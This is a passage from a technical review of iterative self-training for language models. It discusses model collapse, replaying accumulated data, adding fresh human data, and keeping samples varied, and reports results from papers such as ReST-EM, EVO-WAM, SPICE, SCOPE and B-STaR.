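That is 84% with ten samples per round and 98% with a hundred.

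These guarantees depend on the model fitting the data reasonably well. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* presents the 2024 paper's factor as a general feature of accumulation that extends beyond linear regression. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) prove that maximum likelihood estimation, the usual way to fit a statistical model, stays accurate under standard assumptions even as the share of real data approaches zero. They also construct cases that violate those assumptions, where the model fails arbitrarily fast even though the training set still includes the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimation speeds up the decline. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) looks for the exact condition that separates stable from unstable accumulation when fitting bell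 curves. Nobody has shown that large language models meet such conditions.

### The dispute over "model collapse"

Researchers disagree about whether accumulation prevents collapse partly because they define "collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some require the loss on real data to increase, whether by any amount, catastrophically or without limit. Others require changes in what the model generates, such as shrinking variance, missing rare cases or invented content. One depends on whether extra data still help as much as before.

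Different definitions of collapse can lead to opposite conclusions from the same result. In one experiment with a face generator, the error doubled by round five and then levelled off. The team that ran it called this collapse because the error had increased. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, since the error stopped increasing. Someone running a loop still has to decide whether a doubled error is acceptable.

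Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely in web-scale pretraining, where real data remain available, but that the loss of rare cases is a genuine threat. Part of their argument is that total collapse would be very slow. In a simple model with a fixed list of possible outputs, each round draws $D$ samples and copies their frequencies. The expected number of rounds until only one output remains is proportional to $D$ times the starting entropy. With the amount of text on the web, that would take trillions of rounds.

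A self-improvement loop has far fewer samples than web-scale pretraining. Suppose a loop keeps ten solutions to a problem each round, and two methods of solving it start out equally common. If each round copied the frequencies in only the newest ten solutions, one method would disappear after about 13 rounds on average. If each round copied the frequencies in all the solutions kept so far, the chance that two solutions use different methods would fall from 50% to an average of 42% and stay there. These figures are only a rough guide because real models learn from many problems at once, but they show why small loops need old data more than web-scale pretraining does.

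### When the training budget is fixed

Full accumulation takes more compute every round. If training time is proportional to the amount of data, ten rounds take as long as 55 rounds on a single batch. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a version that keeps all the data but trains each round on a random sample of fixed size.

They tried this in five settings, including language-model pretraining and instruction tuning. The loss was always higher than under full accumulation and lower than under replacement. It usually levelled off, while under replacement it typically kept rising. Sampling from the pool is therefore a reasonable compromise, although with uniform sampling, the original data makes up only a tenth of the training set by round ten.

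The same paper tested how much that share matters by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on different mixtures of real instruction data and unfiltered model outputs. Both the number of real examples and their share affected the loss. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones helped. With more real data, adding synthetic examples almost always did harm, and removing them sometimes helped more than doubling the real data did. A verifier could change that result by removing many of the bad examples.

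### Old data in loops with a verifier

A proof that passed a proof checker in round one is still correct in round ten. With a verifier this reliable, old data do not carry the growing error in the regression example. This may be why ReST-EM, which trains each round only on that round's samples, still improved on MATH for three rounds.

Old solutions can have other faults. The earliest ones come mostly from easy problems, and they can use weaker methods than the current model does or contain mistakes it no longer makes. But they may also include rare solutions that the current model would not find again.

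Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues (2026), in *ImProver 2*, address these faults with a replay buffer, a store of old data that the loop mixes into each new round. Their 7B model rewrites proofs in Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker. They trained separate versions to use fewer proof steps, to split proofs into more useful subproofs, or to name fewer outside lemmas. A round runs as follows:

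1. The model writes several candidate rewrites of each proof, and Lean checks them.
2. The program marks a set share of the problems for replay, choosing from those that the model improved in an earlier round. If there are too many, it drops the easiest.
3. For the marked problems, it can combine old and new candidates, removing duplicates, or use only the old ones.
4. It discards problems on which too many candidates succeed, then trains the model to prefer better rewrites over worse ones.

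The scores below are average improvements per theorem on a separate test set, using the best of 16 rewrites:

| Goal | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof steps removed | 0.236 | 0.265 | 0.318 | 0.330 | 0.299 |
| Subproofs added | 0.007 | 0.062 | 0.134 | 0.143 | 0.096 |
| Named lemmas removed | 0.056 | 0.137 | 0.206 | 0.165 | – |

Ahuja and colleagues write in their introduction that the buffer allows steady improvement over many rounds, but performance peaked in round two or three. They attribute the later decline to saturation, meaning the model had already learned the most common ways to improve a proof. They did not compare full runs with and without the buffer, and they retuned the replay share, learning rate and other settings in every round, so the results cannot show how much replay contributed.

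*EVO-WAM* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in robotics. It trains a model to predict both a video of a robot performing a task and the actions needed to perform it. The model generates attempts, each a video with actions, at tasks for which it has no demonstrations. One verifier checks whether the video shows success, and another checks whether the actions match the video. Each round starts from the previous round's model and trains it for 1,000 updates. Half of the training samples come from the original robot recordings and half from the accepted attempts of all rounds so far.

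The team also ran a version that used only the latest round's data. Average success on seven simulated tasks was:

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 26.9% | 58.6% | 60.5% | 57.1% | 53.6% |
| Accumulated | 26.9% | 58.3% | 66.6% | 63.6% | 68.0% |

The policies barely differ in round one, when there are no earlier attempts to keep. By round four the gap is 14.4 points, about eight standard errors with 1,400 trials per score. Both policies start from the same model, and the gap is much larger than the 3-point dip in the accumulated run. However, each policy was run only once, so the standard error does not account for variation between training runs.

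Zhou and colleagues do not say whether the latest-round version also dropped the original recordings. If it did, some of the gap may come from losing them. The gap may also arise because accumulation gave the model more distinct examples. By round four the pool held 5,005 accepted attempts, of which 1,592 were new. With the same number of updates, training on the new ones alone would have used each attempt about 80 times instead of 26. A replace-multiple version, with 5,005 new attempts, would show whether old data help because of their variety or because there are more of them.

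### Choosing what to keep and how to weight it

The original data should stay in the training mix, and giving it a fixed share is safer than sampling uniformly from a growing pool. In the regression example, if every round trains on half original data and half output from the latest model, the error levels off at 0.133, below the 0.164 limit for full accumulation. This mix also needs no more than two batches per round. *EVO-WAM* used the same one-to-one ratio. After four rounds, its model succeeded on 84.8% of trials on the original 43 tasks, compared with 85.8% for a model trained only on the recordings.

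Accepted outputs are also worth storing, along with the round, the model checkpoint and the version of the verifier that accepted them. These records make it possible to recheck the pool if the verifier turns out to be faulty. When data accumulates, any output the verifier wrongly accepted stays in the pool for every later round. In a sample of attempts that passed both of *EVO-WAM*'s checks, 14% failed when a simulator carried out the actions.

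Deduplication should compare only solutions to the same problem. Removing exact copies after standardising spacing and variable names takes little compute and loses little useful data. Near-duplicates need more care, because two solutions with similar wording may use different methods. A limit on solutions per problem, like the ten in ReST-EM, matters more as the pool grows. When a problem exceeds the limit, it makes sense to keep the solutions that differ most from one another. Self-play systems also replay old problems, which a later section covers.

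Giving old data less weight is risky. In the regression example, suppose each batch, including the original one, loses half its weight every round. The error reaches 0.36 by round ten, which is worse than replace-multiple, and continues to grow by 0.025 per round. The newest batch always has about half the total weight, so its noise never averages out. If age weighting is necessary, it should apply only to generated data, and the original data should keep their fixed share.

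A loop with a good verifier has more reason to favour recent data, because a stronger model solves problems that earlier ones could not. Neither *ImProver 2* nor *EVO-WAM* compares different ways of weighting data by age. Preference pairs probably lose their value fastest, since they train the model to avoid mistakes it may no longer make. A correct solution to a hard problem can remain useful much longer. Selecting data by the current model's solve rate is therefore a better starting point than selecting it by age.

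Developers can test the value of old data directly in one round by training two copies of the same checkpoint, one on the accumulated pool and the other on only the newest data, with the same number of updates and the same share of original data. If the budget allows, they can train a third copy on enough new outputs to match the size of the pool. Comparing the copies' pass@1, pass@k and scores on other tasks then shows whether the old data help, and whether generating more new data would work as well.

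## Adding fresh human data

Keeping old data limits the damage from repeated training, but it gives the model nothing new to learn. Fresh data is material from outside the loop that the model has neither produced nor already trained on. "Human data" can mean four different things, which vary in price and in how much work they leave to the loop:

| Kind | Example | What the loop still has to produce |
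|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions | A proof written out in full | Nothing for that problem |
| Problems | A question with its answer, or a task with unit tests | The solutions |
| Documents | A textbook chapter or an encyclopedia article | Questions, answers and solutions |
| Judgments | A person's choice between two outputs | The outputs |

Judgments mostly serve to build or correct verifiers, which a later section covers.

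### Why retraining needs new information

Suppose a model estimates the average of a bell curve with variance 1 from 100 real measurements. Its expected squared error is 0.01. It then generates 100 measurements of its own, and the next model takes the average of all 200. The generated values scatter around the first model's estimate, so they add no information about the true average, only noise, which raises the expected squared error to 0.0125.

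*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves a general version of this. Let $D_0$ be the original data and $D_1$ the next round's training set. Suppose the process that produces $D_1$ is known and depends on the truth only through $D_0$. Then for any estimate $\hat\theta_1$ based on $D_1$, there is an estimate based on $D_0$ alone that does at least as well on real data.

To find it, imagine generating $D_1$ many times from the same $D_0$, training on each version and averaging the results. That average, $\hat\theta_0=\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_1\mid D_0]$, depends only on $D_0$. If the loss function $\ell$ is convex, the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses:

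$$\ell(\hat\theta_0,x)\le\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat\theta_1,x)\mid D_0\big]$$

The proof still works if $D_1$ includes all of $D_0$, so it covers accumulation too.

The theorem compares a round of retraining with the best possible use of the original data, which real training rarely achieves. A model that hasn't learned everything in $D_0$ can still improve with more training, as in the accumulation experiment on children's stories. The theorem also doesn't apply to a loop with an answer key, because the key adds information about the truth that is not in $D_0$.

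### How much fresh data is enough

Bakshi and Chakraborty also work out how the error changes when every round includes some fresh data. Their model is a very simple language model, which predicts the next word by copying the frequencies in its training set. In round $t$ it trains on $n_t$ examples. Each one comes from the real source with probability $\alpha_t$ and from the previous model otherwise, and the loop discards all older data. The expected squared error $R_t$ then follows

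$$R_t=\frac{(n_t-1)(1-\alpha_t)^2R_{t-1}+n_0R_0}{n_t}$$

The first term in the numerator comes from the previous model's error, which fresh data dilutes. The second comes from the sampling noise in the new training set. If the sample size $n$ and the fresh share $\alpha$ stay fixed, the error approaches

$$R_\infty=\frac{R_0}{1-\frac{n-1}{n}(1-\alpha)^2}$$

With $n=100$, the error as a multiple of $R_0$ is:

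| Fresh share | After 1 round of retraining | After 3 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.99 | 3.94 | 10.47 | 100 |
| 10% | 1.80 | 2.96 | 4.60 | 5.05 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.32 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the sample size is fixed, later models are never better than the first, whatever share of the data is fresh. But if the sample size keeps growing and the fresh share stays above some positive minimum, the error goes to zero. For example, if 10% of the data is fresh and each training set is 100 examples larger than the last, the error rises to 1.39 times its starting value in the second round of retraining. It drops below the starting value in the eighth round and reaches 0.80 times that value in the tenth.

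By then, the loop has used about 650 fresh examples. Training once on those and the original 100, with no generated data, would reduce the error to 0.13. In this setting the generated examples only make the model less accurate, so a developer who knows which examples are real should train on those alone. Generated data is worth using when something outside the model, such as a verifier, has selected it.

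A small share of fresh data can also have no effect. Bakshi and Chakraborty describe a learner that can choose between only two bell curves and starts with the wrong one. It keeps choosing the wrong one until fresh data makes up at least half of each training set.

### When human data runs short

Models generate text faster than people write it, so the fresh share tends to shrink over time. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* gives the exact condition under which accumulation still works when fitting bell curves. Let $\alpha_t$ be the fresh share of the batch added in round $t$, $b_t$ the size of that batch and $N_t$ the size of the whole pool afterwards. The error goes to zero if and only if

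$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\alpha_t\,\frac{b_t}{N_t}=\infty$$

Each term is the fraction of the pool that is newly added real data. With equal batches, $b_t/N_t$ is roughly $1/t$, so the sum behaves like $\sum\alpha_t/t$. If the fresh share falls as $1/\sqrt t$, the error levels off above zero, but a share that falls as $1/\ln t$ is large enough to avoid this. Those shares are 10% and 22% in round 100, and 1% and 11% in round 10,000.

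Few developers will run thousands of rounds, so the speed of improvement matters more than the limit. The same paper derives it for a constant fresh share:

| Fresh share of each batch | Growth in the pool needed to halve the squared error |
|---|---|
| More than 50% | 2 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 10% | 32 times |
| 1% | About 10¹⁵ times |

When more than half of each batch is fresh data, the error falls at the same rate as with real data alone, but from a higher level. When the fresh share is small, the error can rise before it falls. In a simulation with 20 original examples, batches of 10 and a fresh share of 10%, the error first rose by 25%.

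An experiment with an image generator partly agreed with the theory. The generator improved whenever its training data included new photographs, and it improved faster when their share was larger. Without new photographs, it never improved on its first version. When the share was small, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

### Repeated pretraining on a model's own text

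Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, ran an unfiltered loop on OLMo-2, a family of open language models with published training data. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens of text and then continued its pretraining on them. As a control, the team gave the starting models one round on a billion tokens from Dolmino-Mix, the corpus that OLMo-2's developers used for the second stage of pretraining. The scores are averages over six benchmarks:

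| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Control: one round on Dolmino-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 60.6 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 | 65.3 |

The decline is small but occurs in every round. Neither starting each passage with 64 tokens of real text nor filtering by perplexity prevented it. After one round, the three filtered versions of the 7B model scored between 59.5 and 59.9. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model's own predictions, so this filter adds no outside information. GPT-4o judged the 7B model's text better than the original pretraining text in 11% of comparisons in round one and 1% in round three.

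The control shows that the training settings were not the cause, but also that new text does not guarantee a gain. The 13B model's average stayed the same, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.4 to 59.1.

### Self-play with a few thousand human examples

In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver tries to answer them. R-Zero is a self-play method that uses no human examples and takes the solver's majority answer as correct. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, added a small set of human questions and answers to it. They call the result R-Few. Each cycle runs as follows:

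1. The proposer sees between zero and five randomly chosen human examples and writes new questions. Its reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time.
2. The solver attempts both the new questions and the human ones, eight times each.
3. A filter keeps questions of medium difficulty from both sources.
4. The solver trains on those, with extra weight on the human examples.

The proposer trains for five steps and the solver for ten, and the full run has ten such cycles. The human examples are a random 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web. The team compared R-Few with General-Reasoner, which trained on the whole collection. The scores are averages over nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning:

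| Training | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | 2,320 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement over the base model came from self-play without human examples. The first 2,320 human examples added 1.7 points for the 4B model and 1.4 for the 8B model, and the next 9,280 added 0.8 and 1.6. Training on the full collection was still clearly better for the 4B model, but on the 8B model R-Few did about as well with a twentieth of the data. Yu and colleagues report no error bars for these averages, so its 0.7-point lead over General-Reasoner is weak evidence of a real difference.

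The human examples do not account for all of R-Few's lead over R-Zero either, because R-Few also added the difficulty filter and a warm-up stage for the proposer. On the mathematics benchmarks, the 8B model averaged 67.6 with R-Zero and 71.0 with R-Few. Without the difficulty filter, R-Few scored 69.1, so the filter may account for about half of the difference. A run with the filter but no human examples would show how much the examples contribute, but the paper does not include one.

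The human examples also appear to have stabilized the proposer's questions. R-Zero's questions became much more repetitive in the first 50 steps and then much longer, while R-Few's changed little in repetitiveness or length. When the team drew the human examples from a single subject, the model usually improved most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped broadly.

### Self-play based on documents

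Documents are usually the cheapest kind of human data because people don't have to write questions or answers for them. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used 20,000 documents from mathematical and general web text. One model plays two roles. As proposer, it reads a document and writes a question that the document answers. As solver, it has to answer the question without seeing the document. The run used 128 documents in each of 640 short iterations, so each document came up about four times.

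Self-play with documents raised average scores on eleven benchmarks by 5.7 to 11.9 points for four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-4B-Base went from 35.8 to 40.7 without documents and to 43.9 with them, so about 60% of its gain came from self-play alone.

The type of document largely determined what the model got better at:

| Documents | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
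| None (base model) | 40.3 | 27.9 |
| Mathematical only | 53.4 | 29.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 |

The base models had probably seen much of this text in pretraining, so new facts may not be the main benefit. Documents also give the loop a more reliable source of correct answers. Liu, Jin and colleagues note that R-Zero's performance, without such a source, declined after three or four rounds as the accuracy of its majority-vote answers fell from 79% to 63%.

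Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, extended the approach to tasks with no single right answer, such as planning and long-form writing. The proposer writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, and the solver can search Wikipedia but does not receive the article itself. A frozen copy of the starting model reads the article, writes a list of marking criteria and grades the solver's response. After three rounds, the averages on eight benchmarks were:

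| Model | Start | SCOPE | Training on about 9,000 curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

The curated prompts came with marking criteria, which made them a fairly expensive kind of human data. SCOPE matched their results using only an encyclopedia, though it needed more computation. Some of the early gain came from learning how to use the search tool, and the team did not run a version without documents.

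Kwan and colleagues continued the Qwen3-8B run for six rounds, which makes it one of the longer records of a loop that kept improving:

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| Gain | – | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Wikipedia still had plenty of unused articles in round six, so a shortage of documents cannot explain why the gains shrank.

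Documents help only if the tasks depend on them. SCOPE rejects tasks that have little to do with the source article or that refer to people and things too vaguely for the solver to look them up. Without these checks, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks, and by round three the score had fallen to 37.4, slightly below the starting model's.

### Human solutions compared with the model's own

Worked solutions usually take experts the most time to write, and a model may learn less from them than from its own correct solutions. Singh and colleagues tested this with PaLM 2 on about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. They fine-tuned one copy on a human solution to each question and another on one of the model's correct solutions, chosen at random. The second copy scored higher on the test set. Using several solutions per question and running more rounds raised the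 score further.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's own solutions are easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would already write. This may not be the whole explanation, because the smaller PaLM 2-S also learned more from PaLM 2-L's solutions than from human ones.

These results are consistent with the theorem about fresh information, because people wrote the questions and the answer key. The key was used to select which of the model's solutions to train on. The experiment shows that a loop can work without human-written solutions if it has human-written answers.

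The test also left out the roughly 2,500 training questions for which the model had found no correct solution. Human solutions could be much more valuable for those questions, because the loop has no correct solutions of its own to train on. The experiment is from 2023 and covers one family of models and one type of problem.

### Which human data to buy

New problems with answers or tests are usually the best first purchase for a loop with a reliable automatic check, because they bring in outside information and the model can write the solutions itself. A moderate number can be enough to start with. Singh and colleagues saw significant gains with only 1,000 MATH questions. The largest gains came on questions the base model answered correctly 25% to 75% of the time, so it makes sense to test the current model on a sample from the supplier before buying the rest.

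Documents are a better choice when the loop has to cover a broad subject or when nobody has written suitable problems. They should match the abilities the developer wants to improve, as the SPICE results show. The model has to write its own questions and answers from them, so the loop needs checks like SCOPE's and regular audits of the answers.

Worked solutions are worth buying for two narrower purposes. The first is to start the loop when the model solves too few problems on its own, as the medical loop described at the beginning did with 1,000 worked examples. The second is to cover problems the model hasn't solved after many attempts. Buying solutions to problems it already solves is probably a waste.

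### How to mix it in

Every example needs a permanent label showing its source. Without one, a developer cannot change the share of human data later or go back to training on human data alone. If the generated data has passed no outside check, in theory it is best left out, or at least kept below half of each new batch. Nobody has established a similar threshold for verified data. An even split between original and generated data, as in the robotics experiment *EVO-WAM*, is a reasonable place to start.

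Developers can give a small set of human examples extra weight so that generated examples do not swamp it. Yu and colleagues weighted theirs by a factor of 2. However, human examples are no longer fresh once the model has trained on them, and extra weight will not help a model that has already overfitted to them.

Rationing human data just to keep its share constant has no benefit. In the calculation with 650 fresh examples, using them all at once gave a sixth of the error of spreading them over ten rounds of mixed data. A better reason to hold back part of the budget is to spend it later on the problems that the first few rounds show the model cannot solve.

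The one-round trial suggested for old data can also show which kind of human data is worth paying for. One copy of the checkpoint trains only on more generated data, and each other copy also gets a sample of one kind of human data. New problems and documents need to be checked against the test set first, because web text often contains benchmark questions, and a higher score from leaked questions would look like a gain from fresh data.

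## Keeping the model's samples varied

New problems add little to a self-improvement loop if the model approaches them all in the same way, so several methods try to keep its solutions varied.

### How training on accepted outputs narrows the samples

Suppose a model uses two methods equally often on a set of problems. Method A gives the right answer in 90% of attempts and method B in 45%, so the accepted solutions include twice as many from A as from B. If each new model copies the proportions in the accepted solutions and the success rates stay the same, the ratio of A to B doubles every round. The model uses method B in 11% of attempts after three rounds and 3% after five.

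Preferring method A makes sense on problems that both methods can solve. But suppose only method B can solve a harder problem, and it succeeds in 20% of the attempts that use it. At first, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If the model's preference for method A carries over to this problem, that chance falls to 20% after three rounds. When every attempt fails, the problem drops out of the training data, and nothing raises method B's share again.

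*AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting imbalance in STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a loop from 2022 that trains on correct solutions to randomly drawn problems. Over ten rounds on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the hard problems entered the training data once or twice each and the easy ones 10 to 13 times. Across six datasets, 72% of the problems in the least-trained quarter were still there three rounds later. In the medical loop described at the beginning, even Zhong and colleagues' strongest model failed all ten attempts on more than 500 of the roughly 8,300 questions.

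### Measuring variety and selection separately

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, split the problem in two. The model has to produce varied correct solutions, which they call exploration, and the verifier has to pick them out, which they call exploitation. They measure the two separately:

- Pass@K-S is the share of problems for which K samples include at least S different correct solutions. With S = 1 it is ordinary pass@k.
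- Reward@K-S is the share of problems for which the S solutions that the verifier ranks highest, out of K, are all correct. With S = 1 it is the accuracy of picking the single best-ranked solution.

Requiring several correct solutions makes the first measure less dependent on luck. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts has an 81% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, but only a 7% chance of four or more.

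The team tracked both measures over nine rounds, more than most earlier studies ran. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on MATH for one pass, then alternated between drawing 32 solutions per problem at temperature 1.0 and training for 500 steps. They moved 4,000 problems from the usual test set into training, for a total of 11,500 training problems, and tested on 500 of the remaining test problems.

One version of the loop used only the answer key. The other added a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. That version gave each solution the reward

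$$r=\mathbb{1}(\text{answer correct})+r_{\text{prm}}$$

where $r_{\text{prm}}$ is the score of the weakest step, on a scale from −1 to 1. The loop kept solutions with $r$ above a threshold of 0. Under this rule a solution with a wrong answer can still get through, if the process model gives all its steps a positive score.

With the answer key alone, greedy accuracy rose by less and less, and the share of distinct equations among the correct solutions fell sharply. Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined. The process model largely prevented the fall in distinct equations, perhaps because the answer key alone tends to favour similar lines of reasoning. Reward@K-S kept improving on MATH. Zeng and colleagues therefore suspect that exploration is the main bottleneck, although they write in the abstract that selection also gets worse.

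Their later comparison, with 64 samples per problem, shows the narrowing in more detail. The loop with only an answer key reached a greedy accuracy of 23.0% on MATH, against 17.0% for plain fine-tuning on the dataset's own solutions. The loop's model also solved more problems several times over (a Pass@32-4 of 38.2% against 31.2%), but it solved fewer problems at least once (a Pass@32 of 57.2% against 60.8%).

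### The balance score

B-STaR adjusts the sampling temperature and the acceptance threshold every round. To choose between settings, it needs one number for how useful the accepted solutions to a problem are. If the loop keeps $n$ solutions to a problem and $n'$ of them are correct and distinct, the balance score is

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

The first factor rewards having enough correct solutions, up to a target of $n^*$. The second penalises wrong ones. The target comes from the training budget: B-STaR trains on 67,500 solutions to 11,500 problems each round, or 5.9 per problem, which rounds up to $n^*=6$. Three examples show the trade-off:

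| Solutions kept | Correct and distinct | First factor | Second factor | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three solutions that are all correct score no higher than sixteen of which half are wrong. Capping the first factor at 1 keeps easy problems from dominating the average. Six correct solutions out of six and sixty out of sixty both score 1, so the model can raise the average further only by doing better on other problems.

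With an exact answer key, the second factor is always 1, so the score measures only how close each problem is to having six different correct solutions.

### The controller and its schedule

Each round of B-STaR runs as follows:

1. The current model samples solutions to 600 training problems at each temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1.
2. A program computes the average balance score for every combination of temperature and threshold, with thresholds from −1 to 1, and selects the best.
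3. The model samples 64 solutions to every training problem at the chosen temperature, and the loop keeps those above the chosen threshold.
4. Training continues from the previous round's model for 500 steps.

Zeng and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Changing the temperature requires new samples, though changing the threshold does not. If the trial also draws 64 solutions per problem, testing eight temperatures on 600 problems adds about 42% to the round's sampling. Testing only the last round's temperature and its two neighbours would reduce that to about 16%.

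On MATH, the controller set the threshold to 0 in the first round and lowered it to −0.1 for all the others. The temperature changed more:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Balance score | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The early model makes many mistakes, so a low temperature helps it find enough correct solutions. The later model is more accurate but repeats itself, so a higher temperature helps it find more distinct ones. The dip in round seven is probably noise. The team repeated the run with steps of 0.05. The temperature moved up and down even more, but the final balance score rose only from 0.679 to 0.684, so several temperatures evidently work about equally well.

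### B-STaR's results

The main comparison was with the same loop at a fixed temperature of 1.0 and a fixed threshold of 0. Both used the process reward model and Mistral-7B. The scores are greedy accuracy:

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1.0 and 0 | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Only the threshold adjusted | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Both adjusted (B-STaR) | 53.8% | 27.8% |
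| Fixed at 1.1 and −0.1, B-STaR's final settings | 40.4% | 18.2% |

The last row is the best evidence for a schedule, because the settings that suited the final rounds did worse than the defaults when used from the start. None of the other fixed combinations tried in a search matched B-STaR either. Still, the last row differs from the first by only 0.1 in each setting, which is a small change to cause a drop of 5 or 6 points. Either the early rounds are very sensitive to the settings or results vary a lot between runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs that would show which.

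Adjusting the threshold added little on GSM8K. Elsewhere the paper gives B-STaR's own GSM8K score as 53.1%, which would make the contribution zero.

B-STaR also kept its samples more varied. On MATH, its Pass@32 was 67.2%, against 62.6% with fixed settings, and its Pass@32-4 was 42.2%, against 39.2%. Its lead in greedy accuracy is less certain, because it scored 3.4 points above another loop that also used the process reward model (24.4%), and that gap is less than two standard errors on 500 problems.

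With Llama-3.1-8B, a stronger model, the lead was much smaller. B-STaR beat the best of the other loops by 1.4 points on GSM8K, 1.0 on MATH, 1.0 on APPS and 0.8 on ARC-Challenge. The team was limited to 48 samples per mathematics problem in this test, which may have reduced the benefit.

Results without a process reward model are mixed. In Zeng and colleagues' own tests on programming and science questions, B-STaR beat the fixed-temperature loop by about 2 points, though it could adjust only the temperature. When Koh and colleagues reran B-STaR with an answer key and Llama 3.2 3B, it scored below plain STaR on ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and CLadder, a test of causal reasoning. They used only five samples per problem, too few to reach a target of six correct solutions, and they note that a process reward model might have helped considerably.

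### When a higher temperature helps

A higher temperature helps when the model solves most problems but keeps producing the same solutions, or when its most frequent answer to a problem is wrong. It hurts when the model is already making many mistakes, because small chances of error add up over a long solution. If each token has a 0.1% chance of sending the reasoning off course, a 200-token solution has an 82% chance of staying on course. At 0.5% per token, that chance falls to 37%.

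With a reliable verifier, those failures waste computation but don't reach the training data. With a weak one, many do. The table shows the share of accepted solutions with faulty reasoning, if the verifier accepts all sound solutions:

| Sound solutions among the samples | Verifier accepts 5% of faulty solutions | Verifier accepts 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 14% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |

The 25% column covers four-option questions graded with an answer key, where a flawed solution can still end on the right letter by chance. High temperatures therefore call for more caution in multiple-choice loops than in loops that check numbers or run unit tests.

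A developer can choose the temperature for a particular loop by running a trial on a few hundred training problems. At each temperature, the developer counts the problems that have enough distinct correct solutions and audits a sample of the accepted solutions. If the count rises at a higher temperature and the audited accuracy holds, the higher temperature is worth using. Tests should keep the temperature fixed, or a change in sampling could look like a change in the model. In prolonged training, a higher temperature only delays the loss of entropy, as a later section explains.

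### Limiting the number of solutions per problem

Temperature changes the variety of solutions to each problem. It does little about the imbalance between problems, for which the simplest remedy is a cap like the ten per problem in ReST-EM. Suppose half of a loop's problems are easy, with a 90% solve rate, and half are hard, with a 5% solve rate. With 32 attempts at each, the hard problems' share of the training data is:

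| Cap per problem | Accepted solutions per easy problem | Accepted solutions per hard problem | Hard problems' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 28% |

A cap is easy to apply, but it can only discard data. In this example, 19% of the hard problems have no correct sampled solution, and a cap can't add them to the data. A cap also has no effect if it is at least as large as the number of samples.

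### AdaSTaR: choosing which problems to sample

AdaSTaR, the method that Koh and colleagues propose, changes which problems the loop attempts. For each problem it records the last round in which the model attempted it and the share of those attempts that succeeded. A round then works like this:

1. The loop takes problems from a queue. Those that have waited longest come first, and among equals, those with the lowest success rate.
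2. The model makes two attempts at each, and the loop keeps the correct solutions.
3. Sampling stops as soon as there are enough solutions for the round, which is 320 in the first round and 20% more in each later one.
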